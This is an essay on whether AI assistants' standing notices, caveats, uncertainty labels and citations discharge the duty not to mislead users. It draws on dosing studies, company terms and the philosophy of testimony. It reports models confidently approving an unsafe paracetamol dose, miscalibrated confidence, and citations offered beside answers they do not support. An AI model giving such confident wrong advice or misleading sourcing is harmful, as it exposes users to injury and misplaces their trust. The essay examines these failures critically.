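# Do disclaimers and citations discharge an AI assistant's duty not to mislead its users?

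## What are these notices and citations, and what duty are they meant to meet?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that produces text from statistical patterns in a very large body of writing, and each sometimes states falsehoods in the same tone as truths. The companies that make them know this and display a notice under the conversation that the assistant can make mistakes. They also link to sources, and some indicate the system's confidence in an answer. Ethics, law and experiments all bear on whether these measures settle who is to blame when a user believes a false answer and acts on it.

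In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models 230 everyday questions about paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) and ibuprofen. In answer to one question from Reddit, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, approved taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. It checked only the daily total, which equalled the general maximum of 4,000 mg, and missed the 1,000 mg limit on a single dose.

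The experiment used the models without the features of a consumer app. Such an app might put a grey line beneath the answer saying that the assistant can make mistakes, and beside it a link to the manufacturer's label, which gives the right limit. If a user reads the answer, doesn't open the link and swallows four 500 mg tablets, who is responsible for what follows?

The same experiment makes it quite believable that an assistant would put a correct source next to a wrong answer. When Kousar and colleagues gave the models a sheet of dosing facts, GPT-4o-mini still approved 40.4% of the prohibited doses, compared with 48.2% without the sheet, and the median change across the eight models was zero. Asking GPT-4o-mini again would rarely have exposed the error, since on average 92.6% of its five answers to a question agreed with each other. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-terra, did better but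 still approved 14.9% of the prohibited doses.

### The devices

Four devices are in common use. A standing notice is a fixed line that appears with every answer. An in-answer caveat is a warning in one particular answer. An uncertainty label is a word, number, colour or highlight that indicates how likely an answer or claim is to be right. A citation is a link or reference that the assistant offers as support for a statement. These devices differ in whether they apply to all answers or only one, whether they identify what may be wrong, and whether they help the user check.

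| Device | Which answers it concerns | Does it say what may be wrong? | Does it help the user find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | All of them | No | No, beyond a general advice to check |
| In-answer caveat | This one | Often | Only if it names something to check |
| Uncertainty label | This one, or one claim in it | It marks where the doubt lies, seldom why | By showing where to look |
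| Citation | One statement | No | Yes, if the source exists and bears on the statement |

The standing notice is the weakest of these measures because errors are not spread evenly. Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026), in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, asked four chatbots whether the medication of 100 elderly patients needed adjusting for their kidney function. The chatbots date from October 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. For three of the four, the quality of the answers fell as the patients' kidney function got worse. A standing notice reads the same under every answer, so users can't tell from it when an answer is more likely to be wrong.

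Uncertainty labels could follow it if the signal behind them is reliable. In the paracetamol and ibuprofen test, Kousar and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10, and the average rating differed only modestly between right and wrong answers. A label showing that rating would have done very little to help the user with the four tablets judge the answer.

Unlike a notice, a citation expresses no doubt and, if anything, gives the reader a reason to believe the answer. OpenEvidence (2026), the company behind a medical search tool for clinicians, attributes doctors' trust to the principle that "every OpenEvidence answer is sourced, cited, and grounded in the peer-reviewed medical literature". Its newest feature grades the strength of the studies behind an answer, which is different from checking that the answer follows from them. Two months after that announcement,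 UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) described a study in which the tool gave mistaken dosing recommendations for a heart medication and, on a question about managing miscarriage, summarised research that did not apply, an error that a top grade for the research would not have revealed.

### Why a model can be wrong so fluently

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) finds a source of confident error in each of the two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to reproduce the distribution of a large body of text. Producing a valid statement is in a sense harder than judging whether a given statement is valid, and Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of erroneous output is at least roughly twice its error rate on that yes-or-no judgement, even if the training text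 contains no mistakes. Facts that follow no pattern are the worst case. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Spelling does follow patterns, so the model can give a false date in a flawless sentence. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing always scores at least as well as admitting ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the human raters whose preferences guide this later stage often favour confident answers over hedged ones. The paracetamol answer went wrong in another way, by misapplying a rule, but it would sound just as confident to a user.

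Whether such errors are avoidable bears directly on blame. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of them across all inputs, and infers that, if the proof is correct, the practical aim is to manage and disclose errors, which seems to support the use of notices. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, though it would be useless. How readily a model answers when it is unsure depends partly on how its maker trains it, and current models answer very readily. When researchers put health questions to five popular chatbots, they judged about half of the responses problematic and counted only two refusals, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice 50% of the time, study finds*.

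### Lying, misleading and carelessness

To lie is to assert what one believes to be false, normally in order to make someone else believe it. Deceiving is causing a false belief on purpose, by whatever means; a true sentence or a well-timed silence will do. Both need an intention. Misleading, in the sense that matters here, does not. A speaker misleads when what she says, implies or leaves out gives the hearer a false belief, whether or not she meant it to. (Some philosophers keep the word for deliberate deception by means of true statements, which would make it useless for cases like the paracetamol one.)

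In law, a person commits negligent misstatement if she owes the hearer a duty of care but makes a false statement without taking reasonable care, and the hearer relies on it and suffers a loss. English law separates this from the tort of deceit, which requires the speaker to know that the statement is false, or be indifferent to whether it is true, and to intend the other person to rely on it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes or intends anything, and so about whether it can lie. The case of the user with the tablets doesn't depend on the answer. Nobody at the provider, the company that makes the assistant and sets its notices and terms, wanted him to take a double dose, so it is hard to accuse the provider of lying or deceit. It could still have misled him or been negligent. The notice can even count against the provider, because a company that prints "can make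 mistakes" under every answer can hardly say later that it did not foresee any.

In this report, the duty not to mislead is the duty not to cause false beliefs by what one says, implies or leaves out, when one could reasonably avoid it. Because makers can design a chatbot to refuse when it is uncertain, *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* concludes that giving an answer at all leads the user to think the information has some reliability. If so, the paracetamol answer also implied that the assistant could handle the question. To discharge the duty is to do all that it requires, so that no blame remains if harm follows. A notice might well lessen the blame without removing it.

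### Relying too much and too little

Researchers who study how people use these systems classify outcomes by whether the answer was right and whether the user accepted it. The table below follows the scheme in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of the research by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu at Microsoft.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
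| Answer is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The table classifies reliance by outcome, which can be unfair to the user. Passi and colleagues relay an example in which a person gets a task right 60% of the time and the machine 99.999% of the time. An unsure person who defers to the machine in the one case in 100,000 where it fails has overrelied according to the table, but has acted sensibly. The alternative is to grade the user's strategy by whether he accepts answers where the system can be expected to do better than he would alone. To follow that strategy, he needs some idea of how often the system fails on questions like his, and a notice that it "can make mistakes" doesn't include an error rate.

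Notices are supposed to reduce overreliance, but a drop in overreliance doesn't by itself show that a notice has worked, because users may also reject more right answers. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a user who sees no notice accepts 90% of each kind, or 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. A notice then makes him warier of every answer, and he accepts 60% of each kind, or 48 right and 12 wrong. His overreliance has dropped by a third, but he now rejects 32 right answers instead of 8, so his appropriate decisions (accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones) fall from 74 to 56. He is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, yet an experiment that counted only the wrong answers he accepted would have recorded an improvement.

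Something similar happened in the dosing test when Kousar and colleagues added a reminder to check dose, timing and missing information. GPT-5.4-mini's false approvals fell from 22.8% to zero, but its overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 30.9%, slightly worse than answering "yes" to every question. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reports an experiment with people in which disclaimers and similar interventions reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally did not increase appropriate reliance.

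Blanket wariness can still be good policy in some fields, because the two errors need not do equal harm. An overdose is far worse than a needless headache. In the invented example, the notice prevents 6 wrong acceptances and causes 24 wrong rejections, so it is worth having if a wrong acceptance does more than four times the harm of a wrong rejection. That seems plausible for paracetamol but not for film recommendations. Even where the notice is worth having, it would still be odd to say that it had informed anyone, and if people do best to ignore an assistant's dosing answers, the assistant might as well decline to give them.

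### What a notice could be said to achieve

Arguments about notices often treat three claims as one: that the notice changes what users do, that it protects the provider legally, and that it meets the duty not to mislead. Any of them can be true while the others are false.

Experiments have to establish whether notices change behaviour, which can mean several things. Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). They also divide verification into attempting a check and catching the error. The user might doubt the paracetamol answer and take the tablets anyway. Or he might check the label but miss the error because he reads the daily limit instead of the single-dose limit. A notice that only raised his scepticism would have had an effect, but it would not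 have protected his liver.

Legal protection depends on each country's contracts, statutes and courts. A clause that no user has read may be enforceable in one country but not in another, and neither ruling establishes that the provider treated the user decently.

Whether the duty is met is a moral question, and success or failure on the other two counts does not settle it. A notice that scares half of all users away from dosing answers has changed behaviour, but the assistant still misleads everyone who stays. Conversely, if an assistant states in large type above the answer that it has not checked the single-dose limit, and a user ignores this and takes the tablets, the warning has failed to change what he did, but most people would put much of the blame on him. What a warning must do to shift blame in this way needs a separate argument. The claims do bear on each other as evidence. A provider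 that learns from experiments that people ignore its notice has little justification for continuing to treat the notice as a warning.

Four parties might be responsible. The model produced the words, but it cannot pay compensation, and blame probably means nothing to it. The provider trained the model, decided how readily it answers and wrote the notice. Often there is also a deployer, an organisation that offers the assistant to its own customers, staff or citizens. If a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website, for example, customers may reasonably assume that it speaks for the pharmacy. Finally, the user chose to act on the answer. Blaming one party does not reduce the blame due to another, so it is misleading to talk of a notice "moving" responsibility between them. A user may be foolish not to read the notice, but that does not make the provider any less careless.

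The person who reads the notice is not always the person who takes the drug. When a doctor looks up a dose in OpenEvidence, the doctor is the user, and the patient sees neither the warning nor the links.

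## What do AI companies tell users, and what do they ask of them?

The standing notices on the main assistants are short and similar. Gemini, Google's assistant, shows the footnote "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it" beneath every conversation, as quoted in BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*. ChatGPT and Claude show similar lines. OpenAI's earlier wording was "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, called it clearly inadequate, when many people were arguing that a lawyer who had filed court cases invented by ChatGPT should have read it. That wording at least gave users some idea of what might be wrong, which Gemini's footnote omits while telling them to check.

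Google has put several notices on AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025) describes a small "Check important info" notice in April 2025 and a test that November of a much larger one, "Double-check important information", at the bottom of the summary. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, states more bluntly that the summaries "can and will make mistakes". Users cannot turn the summaries off, though they can filter a results page down to plain links. In *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews*, Schwartz (2026) noticed in October that even the "AI Overview" heading had disappeared from some desktop results. Readers who don't know that AI wrote a summary are unlikely to apply a warning about AI to it.

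The help pages are much more informative than the notices. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can give wrong dates and definitions, make up quotations and cite sources that do not exist, and that it can sound confident when it is wrong. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* adds that ChatGPT can misread or misquote a source it links to, and asks users to open the links and check whether they support the answer. Anthropic asks users not to treat Claude as a "singular source of truth", to scrutinise any high-stakes advice and to open the websites it cites, since these may hold context that the answer leaves out. Someone who had read all this would have a fair idea of where to look for errors, but users have to go and find these pages themselves.

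The companies also ask users to do a good deal of work. Google wants people to check important information in more than one place and to ask the same question in several ways. Rephrasing may not help much with a model that repeats its errors, as GPT-4o-mini tended to when asked about doses. For business customers, OpenAI recommends keeping a human in the loop for important work. Most of this advice depends on users knowing which information is important, and the man with the four tablets probably thought he was asking something simple.

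### The terms of use

Terms of use are contracts that people accept by using the product. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, anyone who accesses Claude has agreed to them. In its December 2024 terms, OpenAI tells users not to treat output as a sole source of truth and requires them to evaluate its accuracy before using or sharing it. Google tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice, but does so in a help page, *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, rather than a contract. The page also says that Gemini's answers do not represent Google's views and should not be attributed to Google. This second disclaimer is of a different kind, because it concerns whose statement an answer is, regardless of whether the answer is true.

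Microsoft (2025) goes furthest, in the terms for its consumer assistant Copilot that took effect on 24 October 2025. Users must always check what Copilot tells them before they make decisions or act. Further down, the terms state that Copilot "is for entertainment purposes only" and that users should not rely on it for important advice. The first instruction allows users to rely on Copilot after checking, but the second rules out relying on it for anything important. Microsoft gives no warranty of any kind, and users agree to indemnify it, which means covering its losses and legal fees if their use of Copilot leads to a claim against it. They are also "solely responsible" for the results when Copilot carries out a task at their request.

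When the entertainment line spread on social media in 2026, a Microsoft spokesperson called it "legacy language" from Copilot's beginnings as a search companion in Bing, Windows Central reported. Microsoft confirmed that the terms needed updating, according to ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today*. The explanation is less convincing because Microsoft had already revised the terms since Copilot's launch. In its summary of the October 2025 version, the company said it had rewritten and reorganised them to make them clearer and simpler, yet the line remained. The wider services agreement shows no sign of a change either. Its main Copilot amendments, which took effect on 30 September, were a renamed section and a clearer statement of which versions the agreement covers (Microsoft, 2026).

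The terms seem to have done little to inform anyone. If Microsoft no longer thought of Copilot as entertainment, users were agreeing to a description of it that Microsoft did not believe.

### How the companies describe the same products elsewhere

In its public statements, Google emphasizes reliability. Google (2024) said that AI Overviews work very differently from chatbots because the model is tied to the company's search rankings and doesn't answer from training data alone. It claimed that the summaries therefore generally don't "hallucinate" as other products might (quoted in 9to5Google). Google has also called them "helpful" and "reliable", according to Patient Safety Learning's (2026) summary of a Guardian investigation that found false and misleading health information in AI Overviews.

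None of this strictly contradicts "can and will make mistakes", since a reliable system can still make some mistakes. But a user who hears both can't tell whether Google means one error in a thousand answers or one in ten.

Critics of Copilot compare its consumer terms with Microsoft's January 2026 earnings call, where, according to TechRound, chief executive Satya Nadella praised the accuracy of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for office software. The comparison is a little unfair because the consumer terms exclude that version unless a particular app says otherwise, though Microsoft did choose to use the Copilot name for both products.

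OpenAI has been more candid at least once, when an executive gave an error rate. According to New Kerala's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source*, the executive said about 10% of GPT-5's answers were wrong and advised people to use ChatGPT as a second opinion. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, and an average over unspecified questions would not have helped users much in judging its answers about paracetamol.

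Microsoft's *Make clear how well a system can do what it can do* states its guideline for designers in the title, and gives as a good example an early Google notice that "Generative AI is experimental", which linked to further information. Microsoft thinks such a notice could reduce overreliance, but warns that measures of this kind can backfire and advises designers to test them on the system's actual users. A warning only that mistakes are possible does not meet the guideline as worded, because it leaves out how well the system works.

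### The rules for the answer itself

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, and Anthropic's are in a constitution for Claude, the current version of which was published in January 2026. Both companies use these documents to guide training, and both documents cover honesty in the answers themselves.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ask the model to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences. They rank the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, a hedge makes a wrong answer less bad but still leaves the user worse off than no answer would.

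Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to be calibrated, meaning that the confidence it expresses should match how likely it is to be right, and to be open about that confidence. Claude should basically never deceive anyone, including by selecting or framing true statements to create a false impression. Anthropic also counts needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious model, and OpenAI discourages excessive hedging and disclaimers.

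Together, these rules apply to each answer, and a notice outside the answer cannot satisfy them. If a model is 99% likely to be right about one thing and 60% likely to be right about another, and states both flatly, the second answer is overconfident. The grey line underneath doesn't correct this, because the same line appears under the first answer. To comply, the model would have to sound less sure the second time. A company also couldn't satisfy its own rules by moving the line into every answer, since most of those caveats would be needless. In the paracetamol case, a compliant model would have admitted that it had checked only the daily total, or declined to answer.

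These are aims for training, and neither document promises users that any particular answer will meet them. But the aims make it harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to argue that users could expect nothing beyond the notice.

### Warnings inside medical answers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted the disclaimers that models give when answering medical questions. They collected 500 questions of the kind patients type into search engines, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results. Early in 2025, they asked models released between 2022 and 2025 each question three times, then searched the answers for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice.

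| Models released in | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

It is clear enough that disclaimers have become less common, but the rate of decline is less certain. The 2022 figure rests on one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and among the 2024 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash still added disclaimers to 57.2% of its answers. Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the lower figure is hard to reconcile with their own results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models they tested on images, added disclaimers to 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image, and a plain average over the four models is about 10%.

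The differences between subjects are more troubling than the trend. GPT-3.5 Turbo put a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3% of those on medication safety and drug interactions, so questions like the paracetamol one had almost no disclaimers to lose.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and a later study shows how much depends on that choice. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, sent 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025 and graded each of the 908 answers by the strongest warning in it, from none at all up to urgent advice to seek help. In 97% of the answers the model advised seeing a professional, and fewer than 1% contained neither a referral nor a disclaimer. The more urgent the case, the stronger the advice. (GPT-4o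 did the grading and was also one of the four models under test, though its grades agreed moderately to substantially with those of two doctors.)

The two results are compatible. Models seem to have largely stopped telling people "I am not a doctor" while still telling them to see one. Referrals were probably also more common in the second study because all the patients had undiagnosed symptoms and wanted guidance on them, so a referral was the natural reply.

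A referral to a doctor is useful health advice, but the user can't learn from it whether the answer is right. Someone who reads that he can take 2,000 mg now and should see a doctor if the pain persists will take the 2,000 mg. "I am not a doctor" might not stop him either, so its near-disappearance is perhaps less alarming than the 1% figure suggests. He needed a caveat about the single-dose limit, and neither study looked for caveats that specific.

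The warnings also do not reliably appear where they would be useful. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of 300 answers about low back pain, found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but in 28% of answers to questions with images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in all 25 of its answers to text questions and in none of its five answers to questions with images.

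### Where Google puts its health warning

Google has said that AI Overviews will tell people when it is important to seek expert advice or verify what they read. In February 2026 the Guardian's Andrew Gregory tested that claim and reported, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, that no such disclaimer appeared when users first saw medical advice. According to the fuller text that the Irish Examiner reprinted, it appeared only for people who clicked "Show more", below all the additional advice and in a smaller, lighter font. There Google told them that the summary was for information only, that they should consult a professional for advice or a diagnosis, and that AI responses may include mistakes.

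Google did not deny any of this. A spokesperson replied that the summaries do encourage people to seek medical advice, and frequently mention it in their own text "when appropriate". This is believable given what Reis and colleagues found in chatbots, but it addresses only half of the complaint, because advice to see a doctor does not warn users that the summary itself may be wrong.

Sonali Sharma, who led the count of medical disclaimers, told the newspaper that a single summary at the top of the results reassures people and discourages them from searching further or clicking "Show more". If she is right, people who take the summary at face value are less likely to see the warning. Google has since removed AI Overviews from some, but not all, medical searches.

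### The companies' best case

There is a reasonable case for a short notice. Pharmacists, novelists and worried parents may ask the same assistant the same question about a dose for different reasons, and the company cannot know how each will use the answer. Any assistant that answers a wide range of questions will also make some errors. A line of small print takes a second to read and may prompt someone to check. A paragraph of warnings in every answer would waste users' time and break the companies' own rules against needless caveats.

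This argument gives good reason to show the line but little reason to hide it. If a reminder is so small a burden, Google could put one at the top of a medical summary. The point about different users is also weaker than it seems, because the assistant can often judge the stakes from the question. The models that Reis and colleagues tested gave stronger advice as the symptoms became more serious, with no information about the patient beyond what he had typed.

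## When does a warning move responsibility from the speaker to the listener?

A company that prints "can make mistakes" under every answer does so partly to limit its responsibility for what the answer says. Whether that works depends on what responsibility a speaker takes on by speaking. Philosophers who study testimony (how people learn things by being told them) have a theory of this called the assurance view.

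### What a speaker takes on

Suppose a woman with no plan to travel packs a suitcase in front of her flatmate so that he will think she is leaving. She has deceived him without telling him anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* uses this example, which comes from Kant, to show what speech adds. If she says "I am leaving town", she invites him to understand and believe her, and so takes responsibility for the truth of her words. Moran (2005) builds a theory on this idea in *Getting Told and Being Believed*. He argues that a speaker who tells someone something gives him a reason to believe it that differs in kind from evidence, because she freely and openly answers for its truth. Moran calls what she gives a "guarantee", a word Goldberg singles out.

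When a speaker guarantees a claim, the listener has the right to refer challenges back to the speaker. If a tenant believes the boiler is safe because the engineer said so, and a neighbour doubts it, the tenant can refer the neighbour to the engineer. Benjamin McMyler, who also defends this kind of view, treats this right as a distinctive feature of believing someone's word.

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, separates telling a person something from merely asserting it in his presence. A person who is told something can demand a reason, and a speaker who has none has culpably misled him. Someone who only overhears the speaker has no such claim. Hinchman imagines Stephen and Anna going home after visiting her parents. Stephen thinks Anna was cruel to her mother, but telling her so would start a row. He instead muses, as if to himself, that some of the remarks seemed a bit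 cruel. If this works, Anna comes to believe what he said without Stephen ever having to defend it.

### What a disclaimer takes back

Speakers can also openly withdraw the invitation to trust them. Hinchman gives two examples, which resemble a citation and an in-answer caveat. In both, a speaker tells his companion that the Liar Paradox (the puzzle about the sentence "this sentence is false") is older than she thinks. If he is alert, he adds that she shouldn't take his word for it and names the ancient author to look up. He no longer invites her to trust him, but he still asserts the claim and even strengthens it by giving the reference. If he is groggy, he adds that he isn't sure and may be mixing it up with something else, which withdraws the assertion as well.

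On this account, a disclaimer can do a lot, but only if the speaker really withdraws some of their assurance. The groggy man doubts one particular claim, and his companion can tell which one. But "I can make mistakes" applies to every speaker, including those who give their word. A surgeon, for example, can admit to being fallible and still tell a patient that the operation is on Tuesday.

"Double-check it", the second half of Gemini's footnote, is closer to "don't take my word for it". Taken literally, it would mean that Gemini never tells anyone anything and only puts statements in front of people for them to investigate. That is hard to square with a product that replies to a direct question with a direct answer. (Philosophers know the logical side of the difficulty, standing by each claim while doubting the collection, as the preface paradox.)

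Even when a speaker successfully withdraws the invitation to trust, much of the duty not to mislead remains. Stephen never invites Anna's trust, but he is trying to get her to believe something, and if he was careless and it is false, she has a fair complaint. Hinchman would reply that a mere asserter isn't culpable for misleading anyone. That is true only in his narrow sense of misleading, which requires betraying an invitation to trust. The duty not to mislead is wider and also applies when the speaker has not invited trust.

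### Is the listener responsible for his own inference?

An older argument puts much more responsibility on the listener. Jonathan Adler set it out in 1997 as the idea that presumably lies behind Kant's view of lying. The victim of a lie believes exactly what the liar said, but someone misled by a true statement has to draw a mistaken conclusion from it, and as a rational adult he is "fully responsible for the inference he draws". On this view, misleading someone is less bad than lying to him because he is partly at fault. Berstler quotes Adler's passage in *What's the Good of Language?* and then rejects the argument.

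*Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers* (MacIntyre, 1994) recounts how King Friedrich Wilhelm II ordered Kant in 1794 to stop disparaging Christianity. Kant promised, "as your Majesty's faithful subject", to give no more public lectures or papers on religion. The censors would have taken this as a promise for life. But Kant knew that the king was likely to die soon, and after the king's death he explained that he had chosen the phrase carefully so that the promise would bind him only while the king lived. The phrase limited the promise as small print would, and it worked because its readers overlooked it.

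The argument helps a provider less than it seems to, at least in the paracetamol case. The assistant approved the 2,000 mg dose outright, so the man who swallowed the four tablets didn't have to infer anything about the dose. The link is different, because a user who sees the manufacturer's label cited beside an answer will infer that the label supports the answer, and the provider might object that nobody said so.

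Jennifer Saul thinks the protest is worthless. In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), she argues that misleading is no better than lying, all else being equal. In her book of the same year, she answers Adler's version of Kant's argument by comparing two mugging victims, according to the review *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. One keeps to safe streets, while the other wanders through dangerous ones with a bulging wallet visible. The reckless victim did more to bring the mugging about, but his mugger is no less guilty.

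The reviewer agrees that causing something is different from being to blame for it, but isn't happy with the analogy to mugging. A person can be mugged without doing anything, but a listener is misled only if he forms the false belief himself.

This matters less because listeners cannot easily avoid drawing the inference. Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, argues that the inference is not optional, because conversation depends on each side assuming that the other is cooperating, and a listener who draws the usual conclusions is only doing his part. Leth (2022), in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, adds that speakers leave a great deal unsaid, even whether they are serious. If a speaker answered only for her explicit words, she could escape almost any charge by denying that she had meant what she seemed to mean.

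Leth borrows a case from Sherlock Holmes. Holmes asks Inspector Lestrade whether he is armed, and Lestrade replies that as long as he has trousers he has a hip-pocket, and as long as he has a hip-pocket he has something in it. If that something were a beetle, Lestrade's reply would be true, but Holmes would still have every right to complain. Leth concludes that speakers must answer for whatever listeners had good reason to assume. A user who sees a source cited beside a dose has about as good a reason to assume that the source supports the dose as Holmes has to assume that Lestrade is carrying a gun.

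Webber still thinks lying is worse than misleading, because people can get a straight answer from a misleader by asking a blunt question, whereas they can't rely on a liar's answers at all. In a passage that Lee reproduces for students in *Why Lying is a Greater Wrong than Trickery*, Joseph Ellin faults the deceived person for not using this option, since he draws an inference and then "fails to ask the speaker to confirm" it. Neither point helps much with a chatbot that repeats its errors, because it would probably have confirmed the error if the man had asked.

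Ellin's argument also depends on an unstated premise, that the total responsibility for a false belief is fixed. A companion handout, *Responsibility Pie*, makes this explicit with invented numbers. If the total is ten units, and the victim of a lie bears one while the victim of a mere deception bears three, then the liar bears nine and the deceiver only seven. But the total isn't always fixed, since two farmhands who each carelessly leave the same gate open are both fully to blame. A warning therefore excuses the speaker only if it bears on whether she did enough to avoid misleading the listener.

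### Scanlon's hazardous waste

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) includes an account of how far a person's own choice excuses others. Scanlon begins with why choices are worth having. Diners in a restaurant usually benefit when what arrives depends on what they order, since they know their own tastes. But the value of the choice depends on the conditions, and it is very little if they can't read the menu. Having a choice can also matter because denying adults a choice that people normally have treats them as incompetent.

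His main example is a city that has to dig up hazardous waste and move it somewhere safer. The work will release some harmful material into the air. Officials fence off the site, take care to limit how much escapes, and warn residents to stay away. One man hears the warning, gets in anyway out of curiosity, and damages his lungs.

In Scanlon's example, officials cover and fence off hazardous waste and warn residents to stay away, but a curious man goes in anyway and is harmed. Most people would say that he has only himself to blame, and Scanlon agrees that he can't complain about the officials. Scanlon's reason is that they had already done enough to protect him, not that he gave up his right to complain by choosing to go in. The warning was part of that protection because it gave him an easy way to stay safe. The same reasoning applies to a resident who never heard the warning, although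 the officials made every reasonable effort to reach her. She didn't choose to run the risk, but if they did enough for her, she has no complaint against them either. If the officials had instead left the waste uncovered and unfenced, the man's choice would have been just as foolish, but he would have had a complaint against them.

Scanlon doesn't offer a checklist for warnings. Still, three conditions follow fairly naturally from the example:

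1. The warning gives the person a fair chance to understand the particular risk he is running.
2. He can avoid that risk at a reasonable cost.
3. The person who gives the warning has taken the other reasonable precautions.

A clear warning moves responsibility to the listener only if the listener can avoid the danger and the speaker could not easily have removed it. A sign on a poisoned well is little help to a village that has no other water, and putting a sign beside an open pit is a poor substitute for installing a cheap cover.

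### The four tablets

The assistant checked only the daily total for the man with the four tablets. Its answer had a grey disclaimer under it and a link to the manufacturer's label beside it.

The standing notice doesn't give the user a fair chance to understand the risk. He can learn from it that some answers are wrong, which he probably knew, but not that a single dose has its own limit or that the assistant ignored it. If the officials had put up the same sign, "air may be harmful", on every street all year round, it would have been true on the day of the digging, but nobody could have used it to stay away from the site.

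A caveat within the answer can do much better if it states the exact risk, as in "I have compared this with the daily limit only, and single doses have a separate limit." "I am not a doctor" leaves that risk unstated. The link fails here too, because it would only reassure the user.

The condition that the user can avoid the risk is easier to meet, and the link meets it well. The correct limit is one click away, and looking it up takes trivial effort compared with the harm it could prevent. The user could still read the wrong limit and be satisfied, but the specific caveat solves this problem by naming what to look up. The standing notice only partly meets the condition. Checking this one answer would be easy, but the same notice appears under all the others, so a user who took it seriously would have to check everything or guess which answers were dangerous, and checking can take much more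 effort than glancing at a packet.

The notice and the link together may be enough for some users, as a provider might reply, because the notice gives them a reason to check and the link gives them the means. A historian who would look up any date before printing it needs only the link. But the man with the tablets still has no sign that this answer needs checking more than the last fifty did.

The provider's other precautions are a separate matter from the wording of any warning. It could train the assistant to compare a dose with both limits, to quote the dosing instructions from the label, or to decline. These precautions have drawbacks: the reminder that stopped GPT-5.4-mini approving prohibited doses in the test by Kousar and colleagues also halved its accuracy. So it isn't obvious which precautions are reasonable, and a provider that had tested several and adopted the best would have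 a far stronger case than one that had only added a grey disclaimer.

An assistant that can say it hasn't checked the single-dose limit could usually check it, and a precise caveat doesn't excuse it from doing so. City officials who know exactly where the fence has a hole should likewise mend it, even if they have put an accurate sign beside it. A caveat is more useful when the assistant can't check, as when it doesn't know whether the man has liver disease or has already taken a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. Then a plain statement of what it doesn't know, with a question or a reason to stop, may be all that anyone could expect of it.

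### "He knew it could be wrong"

Many people will feel that this excuses the man too easily. Suppose he has used the assistant for a year, noticed several of its blunders and joked about them with friends. He had the packet in his hand and could have read it in ten seconds, but didn't bother. On this view he accepted the risk, as a skier accepts the risk of a fall, and holding the provider responsible treats him as a child.

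This is partly right. He was careless with his own health, whatever the provider did. Scanlon's remark about competence also counts against the simplest remedy, which is for the assistant to refuse every question about medicines. That would take a useful choice away from people who can handle it.

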